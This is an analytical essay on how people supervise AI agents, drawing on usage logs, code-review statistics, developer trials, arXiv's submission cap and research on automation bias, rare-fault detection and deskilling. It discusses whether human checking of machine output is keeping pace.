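Experts set off more work with each prompt. A novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not skill at programming. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow, and notice the unusual case the script gets wrong.

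Expertise still seems to matter, but much of this gap reflects differences in the work that experts and novices bring. When Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, task values, occupations and models, each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with 9 per cent more actions per prompt. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41 per cent (1.09⁴ = 1.41), compared with 140 per cent in the raw figures.

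Sessions with more knowledgeable users also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence of it, such as software passing its tests. Novices reached that standard in 15 per cent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Most of the benefit came from having a working knowledge of the subject, with little added by deeper expertise.

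Programming skill mattered less. People in software occupations reached verified success in 34 per cent of sessions that produced code, compared with 29 per cent for people in other occupations. An agent can apparently make up for most of what a non-programmer doesn't know about code, but less well for a poor understanding of the problem.

A weakness of these comparisons is that the model rated expertise from the same transcript it used to judge success, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that goes badly for reasons unrelated to expertise may therefore make the user look less expert. Anthropic's controls for the type and value of the work don't remove this problem.

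Anthropic says it would change its interpretation if expertise came to make less difference over time, because that would suggest models were starting to supply the judgement that users now bring. Repeating the comparison with later models would be a useful test, especially if researchers measured users' expertise separately from the transcript.

### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch this off, and they can interrupt Claude while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions.

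Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude proceed and step in when something needs correcting. Their higher rate of interruptions suggests they are still watching.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical. It points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones, and still leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. The logs also don't show whether users were watching during those turns.

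As a rough calculation, suppose 100 turns contain ten actions each, and every action needs approval unless the user has switched approvals off. At the rates above, new users would approve up to 800 actions and interrupt 5 times, while experienced users would approve up to 600 and interrupt 9 times. Experienced users would step in about a quarter less often overall, even though they interrupted nearly twice as often. But an interruption may involve more thought than an approval, which can be a reflexive click.

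In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stopped Claude to correct it or give it technical information it lacked (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user wanted to take the next step personally, for example by testing the result.

Claude also involves people by stopping to ask questions. It did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches. People may therefore make some of the planning decisions because Anthropic trained Claude to ask. If a developer trained an agent to ask less, people would probably make a smaller share of the decisions, even if they were just as able to make them.

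The comparison between new and experienced users does not follow a representative group over time. It covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been unusually willing to trust an agent from the start.

### Closer steering or less involvement per task

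These records support two interpretations. One is that people are learning to direct AI more closely and concentrating on the decisions that matter most. The other is that each piece of work gets less human involvement than it used to.

Chat records give some evidence that experienced users steer Claude more closely. People who had joined at least six months earlier worked through tasks with Claude more, and delegated less, than newer users. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 3 to 4 points after allowing for differences in the tasks and other factors. Anthropic had expected experienced users to delegate more. The company suggests that people get better at using Claude with practice, but acknowledges that those who got poor results may have left. Experienced users may also use agents for jobs they want to delegate and chat for those they want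 to discuss.

Most work with Claude Code is also still a fairly close exchange. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew much. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes in January 2026, before shortening somewhat.

The evidence for less involvement per task is broader. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff stepped in during a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The blog posts took 13 rounds in chat but only one prompt in Claude Code. The Codex users who ran five agents at once could give each at most a fifth of their attention.

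People are sometimes less involved in complex work than in simple work. In the API, a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer). Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Chat showed the opposite pattern, with users taking more turns on better-paid work. A complex task gives a chat user more to discuss, while an agent can carry out the extra steps alone.

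On balance, the records support the second description for people who use agents. These users are probably spending less attention on each task and making a smaller share of its decisions, and those are two of the three measures of whether collaboration is deepening. "Closer steering" describes which decisions they keep. The logs don't include the third measure, the removal loss, because nobody ran the same sessions without the user. The success gap between novices and everyone else suggests that knowledgeable users contribute a good deal, but it doesn't show what Claude would have done with only their first prompt.

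Even at the companies furthest ahead, collaboration has not disappeared. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Anthropic's engineers thought they could fully delegate up to 20 per cent of their tasks. A year later the company was instead measuring how much of its AI research and development Claude led from start to finish under supervision. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, that share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude either led or collaborated in more than 90 per cent of the work, so collaboration still accounted for at least 64 per cent. But delegation grew very fast over those six months.

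### Who keeps the records and who labels them

Almost all of these figures come from companies that sell the products. The Codex study's six authors all worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. The direction of any bias is hard to predict, because a company can gain from presenting its AI either as a helpful partner or as able to do the job alone. The larger problem is that outsiders cannot read the conversations to check whether the labels are right. Johnston and colleagues cite one public alternative, SWE-chat, a collection of real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers. These developers often corrected the agent, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that people still step in.

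Anthropic's researchers can't read most of the conversations either, because of privacy rules. They checked some labels against a person's on a small set of chats that users had submitted as feedback. For Claude Code, they checked the labels against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code. This supports the labels for type of work, but no automatic record shows whose idea it was to change the code, so the 70 and 20 per cent figures are harder to verify. In the API study, the model sometimes labelled actions as involving a person when none was involved, so the true shares are probably below 87 and 67 per cent.

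The averages also cover a changing group of people, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If experienced users went from letting the agent run for 60 seconds at a time to 80, and an equal number of newcomers let it run for 40, the average would stay at 60 even though the experienced users were delegating more. The stable length of most turns is therefore weak evidence that habits haven't changed.

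The study of planning and execution decisions also covers only interactive sessions. It leaves out "headless" use, in which someone runs a single prompt with no conversation, and sessions run through other companies' code editors or through kits for building Claude Code into other software. Anthropic calls this excluded use a substantial share of activity. Much of it is automated, as when a firm sets up an agent to respond whenever a test fails. The person who designed that system may have planned it carefully, but makes no decisions when it runs. People's 70 per cent share of planning therefore applies only to interactive sessions, and their share across all agent work is probably lower.

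## Workplace data: what happens to review when output multiplies

Usage logs don't show what happens after the user takes the output away, but workplace records do. The best records are in software development, where each stage of the work is recorded. A programmer saves a group of edits as a commit, then collects commits into a pull request for colleagues to check and merge into the shared code. The team periodically packages the code as a release for users. If machines produce and people judge, programmers should now be spending their time reviewing pull requests. But a team can also have software do the checking, or merge changes that nobody has checked.

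### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared people who adopted AI coding tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting each of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

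| | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with effort at that stage. If the effort stays fixed,

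growth in a stage's output = [θ × Aᵖ + (1 − θ)]^(1/p)

where A is the growth in what arrives and θ is how heavily the stage depends on it. On their estimates p is −3, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises the stage's output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 per cent.

The data don't show anyone waiting for a reviewer, though, and the biggest drop in the table comes before colleagues see the code, perhaps because agents write longer code than people do. Review by colleagues could help explain only the later drop, from 2.5 to 1.3, which may also reflect releases containing more changes than they used to. The model also assumes part of the bottleneck, because it treats partly automated work as useless until a person has reviewed it.

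Users have not obviously benefited from the extra software. New apps have appeared much faster on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store since mid-2025. But people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a similar surge in the company's own code. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about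 4 times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the eightfold increase implies coding agents at least doubled each researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with his modelling.

Once Claude's code is as good as its engineers' code, Anthropic expects them to stop writing code and only review it. Many of its staff think Claude has roughly reached that level. Anthropic also says human review has already become a bottleneck. So far this fits the proposal that people move into evaluation, except that Anthropic is automating the evaluation too.

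### METR's trials of experienced developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how long tasks take a person once prompting, waiting and checking are included, which counting code doesn't show. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 per cent.

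The tools of early 2025 are now out of date, and a follow-up trial suggests that AI now speeds developers up rather than slowing them down. METR began this second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4 per cent less. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes a slowdown of up to 9 per cent.

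METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Suppose AI cuts one of a developer's tasks from 20 hours to 2, while four others take 5 hours each with or without it. The total falls from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45 per cent. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the trial shows no saving at all. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, although it had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some participants.

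Agents also made it harder for some developers to say how long a task had taken them, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. This fits the evidence from usage logs that people who use agents give each task less attention.

### Longer queues and unreviewed changes

The most detailed figures on review itself come from Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026). Faros, which sells software that tracks engineering teams, analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

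| | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median wait for the first review | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

A change that used to spend one day in review would now spend 5.4 days. This is calendar time, so reviewers aren't necessarily reading more carefully or for longer. The change may spend most of that time waiting for someone to come back to it.

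The 31.3 per cent is an increase, not the share of changes that nobody reviewed. If it refers to the number of unreviewed changes per developer, their share of all merged changes rose by only about 13 per cent (1.313 ÷ 1.162 = 1.13), for example from 10 to 11.3 per cent. The figure may also include changes that people reviewed elsewhere. Treude and Baltes (2026) point out in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* that a developer who reviews code in a conversation with an agent may leave no trace on the pull request.

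The more than threefold rise in incidents per pull request is hard to believe, because Faros also reports that monthly incidents rose by 57.9 per cent. Both figures could be true of the same companies only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half (1.579 ÷ 3.427 = 0.46), yet developers merged more of them. The figures may come from different companies, since Faros published any statistically significant measure for which it had data from at least six. Bugs per pull request rose by a smaller percentage than pull request size, so the number of bugs per line may have fallen.

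Faros had no comparison group, and much else may have changed at these companies in two years. Data from a rival vendor, Jellyfish, also suggest that more code doesn't slow delivery everywhere. Its *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* covers 200,000 engineers at more than 700 companies between November 2025 and January 2026. The number of pull requests rose while the time to complete them fell.

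### Who looks at an agent's work

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular public GitHub projects. Of these, 61 per cent had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only about 16 per cent.

That looks like a collapse in human checking, but the choice of projects explains much of it. Some projects review very little, whoever wrote the code. The picture changes in projects with pull requests from both agents and people:

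| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by a person, with or without AI | 30% | 31% |

People were about as likely to look at an agent's work as at another person's, but their comments on agents' work were more often instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a fault. Such instructions made up about 26 per cent of their comments on agents' pull requests, compared with under 2 per cent on people's pull requests.

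Human review of agents' work has also become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14 per cent, the same as for people's pull requests. But for 40.1 per cent of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the code. The corresponding figure for people's pull requests was 21.5 per cent.

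Agents' code gets either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who assigned the task counts as an independent reviewer. A developer who assigns a task and then reads the result has moved from writing code to evaluating it, as in the proposed division of work. But if nobody else reads the code, the team has lost the check by a second person that review used to provide.

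Missing reviews matter less when agents' code is good, and some of it is. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Teams later reversed 6.1 per cent of those written by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for those written by people. Agents' code was also less likely to contain warning signs of a security problem. But developers may have given agents easier jobs, and teams that don't review code closely may miss the faults that would lead them to reverse a change.

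Most merged changes written by agents seem to need little help from reviewers. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports on 717 agent-written pull requests inspected by hand, in which reviewers had to get explicitly involved in 15.4 per cent of the merged ones. When people do review AI-generated code, they take slightly longer to reach agreement. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

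### Handing review to AI

At the companies Faros tracks, AI agents now review 25 per cent of pull requests, up from none in its previous data. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before engineers can merge it. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, sounds more confident. Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026) reports that he told a conference that Anthropic has several Claude agents with different perspectives review code together, and that "we catch pretty much every bug". Several reviewers may well do better than one, but Cherny was giving an impression, which can't account for bugs that nobody has found yet.

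The one-third figure is more informative, because these bugs had already got past Anthropic's engineers. It shows that an AI reviewer adds something to human review, but not that AI could replace it, because Anthropic didn't report how many bugs the AI would have missed that its engineers caught.

Results in public projects are less encouraging. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that maintainers, the people who run a project, merged 45 per cent of the pull requests that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68 per cent of those that only people had reviewed. Contributors also abandoned the AI-reviewed requests more often. The AI reviews may not have caused these differences, because maintainers who don't want a change may never open it, which leaves an AI tool as its only reviewer.

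Faros argues that adding reviewers doesn't fix the underlying problem, and that agents should have to pass automated tests before they submit anything. It would reserve human review for high-risk code, such as anything that affects security. Treude and Baltes found this sorting by risk in 14 of the 50 documents they reviewed on how the software industry is responding to coding agents. Six documents went further and proposed that people review the instructions given to an agent, before the code or instead of it, and one proposed dropping human review altogether.

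Staff at the software company Zed review changes to a tool called Delta inside their conversations with agents instead of through pull requests. By 16 September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes that way. There is little evidence about whether any of these methods works. Treude and Baltes report that none of the measurements in the documents tested whether a new method improves review. They plan an experiment that would give reviewers either the code alone or the code with varying amounts of the agent's record, and count the defects the reviewers find.

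### Projects that turn contributors away

Open-source projects face an extra difficulty because strangers can send them code. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Writing a change used to take enough effort to discourage careless contributors. Now a contributor can produce one in minutes and leave a volunteer to check it.

Treude and Baltes found that restricting contributions was the response that projects had most often adopted:

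- **Ghostty**, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone whom a maintainer hasn't vouched for.
- **Ladybird**, a web browser, accepts code only from its own maintainers.
- **Codex** takes no outside code at all, because OpenAI says that writing it is fairly easy with Codex itself.
- **Rust**, a programming language with 1,281 pull requests open, accepts AI-generated changes only if contributors disclose them and arrange them in advance.
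- **LLVM**, a set of tools for building compilers, bans agents that act without human approval.

GitHub has also let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open, or switch them off entirely.

These rules save reviewers time by giving them less to evaluate. OpenAI's reason also suggests that a stranger's code is worth less than it used to be. A maintainer who can get the same change from an agent has little reason to study someone else's version, although the stranger's idea or bug report may still be valuable.

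The restrictions make it harder for newcomers to earn maintainers' trust by submitting code and to learn from the reviews. Milder rules might avoid some of this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that projects with a policy on AI use tend to have more disclosure and longer discussions during review, though careful projects may also be more likely to write policies.

### arXiv's cap on papers

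Researchers post papers on the arXiv server before journals have reviewed them. Its volunteer moderators have to look at each paper, but they don't check it in depth. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

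Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* puts the number of moderators at 150 to 300, which works out at 135 to 269 papers per moderator that month. The Insider reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence section had grown more than sixfold in two years.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Rejected papers count towards the limit, since they take up moderators' time too. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns to upload.

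Submissions rose anyway, to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by less than 1 per cent, from about 1,345 to about 1,355. They had been growing by nearly 3 per cent a month on average over the previous two years, so the cap may have slowed their growth, although one month is too little to tell.

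A cap on submissions per person has a limited effect if most people submit one paper. Suppose 95 of 100 submitters send one paper a month and the other five send five each, for a total of 120. A limit of two reduces the total to 105, but it returns to 120 if the number of submitters grows by 14 per cent.

The cap could still make moderators' work easier, even while the total rises, if it mainly stops papers from authors who send many poor ones. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small share of authors do this and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

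Another rule is meant to make authors do the checking. CERN Courier (2026) reports that anyone who submits unchecked AI output risks a year's suspension, but only where the evidence is incontrovertible, such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's remarks left in the text. An author who checks the references but not the argument would probably avoid suspension.

arXiv also relies on outside peer review to filter computer science review articles and position papers, according to The Decoder. This shifts work from arXiv's moderators to outside reviewers, whose time is also limited.

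### Agents in other organisations

There are few measurements outside software and publishing. In September 2026 the OECD published a study based on interviews with companies, public bodies and research centres that build, use or govern AI agents. The organisations were using or trying out agents for tasks such as handling documents and databases, administration, cybersecurity and scientific work. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, according to Excélsior's *De copiloto a compañero de trabajo*. People kept a central role in actions that were sensitive, had large effects or were hard to reverse.

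The interviews were exploratory and the organisations were not a representative sample. A company can also keep control of sensitive actions while checking very little overall. It might require a manager's approval for every payment but never look at the thousands of documents that an agent sorts. People would then have moved to evaluating a small part of the work and left the rest to the agent.

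Stanford political economist Andrew Hall asked Claude Code to update a paper on voting by mail that he had published five years earlier. With little prompting, it gathered new data, ran the analysis and drafted a new paper. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the work by hand. The agent had got a lot right, but it had missed some of the data and coded some of the rest incorrectly. Hall concluded that it needed close supervision by someone at PhD level (Axios, *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*).

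Companies that want this much checking may need many more people to do it. Euro Beinat, an executive at the technology investor Prosus, estimates that agents have saved the company the work of more than 1,000 full-time employees, though he says this is hard to measure. In the Financial Times' *Lessons from the agentic AI trailblazers*, he says that if he creates 20 times the work, he needs 20 people to check it. That is true only if checking the work takes as long as doing it used to, and if checking takes a tenth of that time, two people are enough.

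## Studies of how well people check machine work

To evaluate machine work, people have to be able to tell good work from bad, and to keep that ability while doing less of the work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used examples from industrial plants and aircraft to explain why this is difficult.

Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual but has had less practice, because the machine now does the routine work that used to provide it. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants at the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never learn those skills. The most successful automated systems might therefore need the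 most spending on training.

Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit does not carry over directly to someone reading a report, who has more to do than someone watching a dial, but the argument about practice does.

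### Accepting wrong answers and missing what isn't there

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in several uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice or to miss problems because the machine did not flag them. People can also trust a machine too little, like the radiologists who gave an AI's evidence a quarter of its proper weight.

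Doctors reviewing AI-written notes have made both kinds of error. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians reviewed a model's draft discharge notes. An audit of 50 drafts found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. Six drafts left something out, but the physicians left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases when they wrote the notes by hand, so the missing details may not have mattered much.

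Reviewers do well when a draft contains many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on speech-recognition notes in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In simulations, editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes. Omissions were harder to catch than mistakes because the reader has to notice what is missing.

### Rare faults

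People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, re-examined experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When one picture in ten showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the proportion in advance.

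The miss rate rose when Epping and colleagues used the majority verdict of seven students rather than individual verdicts, because a majority vote helps only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of three independent reviewers catches a fault 48.9 per cent of the time, at least two of them catch it 48.4 per cent of the time.

An invented example shows what the prevalence effect means for a firm whose machine improves. A reviewer spends three minutes reading each of 1,000 items, both before and after the improvement.

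| | One item in ten is faulty | One item in a hundred is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 100 | 10 |
| Share that the reviewer catches | 80% | 50% |
| Faults caught | 80 | 5 |
| Faults that get through | 20 | 5 |
| Items read per fault caught | 12.5 | 200 |
| Time per fault caught | 37.5 minutes | 10 hours |

Customers receive a quarter as many faults as before, even though the reviewer has become less reliable. The reviewer now misses 5 faults, but would miss only 2 if still attentive enough to catch 80 per cent. The firm now pays for ten hours of reading for each fault removed, and may well decide to stop checking. If the improved machine also produced ten times as many items, 50 faults would get through, more than before it improved, and reading everything would take 500 hours instead of 50.

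Feedback can reduce how often people miss what they are looking for. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some that have known answers. One in five of the other images was cancerous. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when only a fifth were. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. Planted errors, which can keep reviewers motivated, might therefore also change how often they expect to find something. Bainbridge warned against making the machine itself fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it.

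### Reviewing code and research from current models

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that looking busy is a poor sign of good checking. In the study, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python worked on six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed them but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

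Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time on repairs.

Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. In 23 tasks they ran generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose that error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but did not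 recognise what the result meant.

Knowledge of programming helped participants fix hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share that participants fixed also rose from 28 to 51 per cent after they saw how their first three programs had done. A visible failure may have made them more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is at most a hint.

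The agent was wrong in four of the six tasks, much more often than a firm would tolerate. People tend to overlook defects more often when they are rare (the prevalence effect), so they might catch an even smaller share at work. On the other hand, one participant admitted to making less effort because nothing was at stake. Success rates also varied by defect, from 8 to 75 per cent.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that a scientist working with AI agents also caught a minority of their errors, at 12, 12 and 26 per cent in three real experiments. The agents found many problems through code and logs, while the scientist checked whether results made physical sense. Nobody planted these errors, so the count leaves out any that everyone missed. The percentages also count a trivial slip the same as a mistake that would have ruined the experiment.

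People were also poor at checking one another's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of the eight weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript. In another trial, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 per cent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. A low catch rate for AI output therefore does not show that machine errors are unusually hard to see. The trials do show that human review was never as strong a safeguard as the proposed division of labour requires.

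### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths on the screen. They compared procedures done without the AI before and after it was introduced. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

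Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random. Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues object that the patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study left out how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although one would expect them to if doctors had lost skill. Patient selection alone could produce the result. If doctors used the AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the others would drop even if every doctor was as good as before.

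A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
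| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it in their other procedures, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have depended on it. The margin of error for this group includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

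Aviation provides evidence from work closer to a reviewer's. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that pilots who relied on automation largely kept their hand-flying skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. By contrast, two pooled analyses of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' skills. But students using calculators still had to work out how to approach the problem, and a language model can do that for them too. It is not yet known whether people who only review a model's work will stay good at reviewing.

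### Help from evidence and critiques

A reviewer may recognise a fault when a machine points it out, even if they could not find it unaided. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) tested several kinds of help for online workers judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences and individual workers about 75.1 per cent, but people did better than the fact-checker on 280 sentences where it had low confidence.

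On those 280, workers without help were right 69.3 per cent of the time. Giving them the fact-checker's search results and quotations from its sources raised this to 73.3 per cent. No other form of help made a significant difference. When the AI was right, workers who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86 per cent of the time, up from 71.3 per cent without help. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided workers, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

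In a later round, workers from the same pool had had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full analysis, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Perhaps practised workers can find the useful evidence themselves, so that the tool mainly adds errors.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, the form of help matters because explanations reduce over-reliance when an answer is easier to check than to work out. A reader can compare a quotation with a claim in seconds, but may have to redo the research to find the flaw in a fluent argument.

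Machine critiques can list many more faults than a person would find alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, which people also find hard to see. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also found large differences between systems. The best caught 82 to 84 per cent of the inserted errors classed as "general issues", while the weakest missed most errors of any type, even blatant ones.

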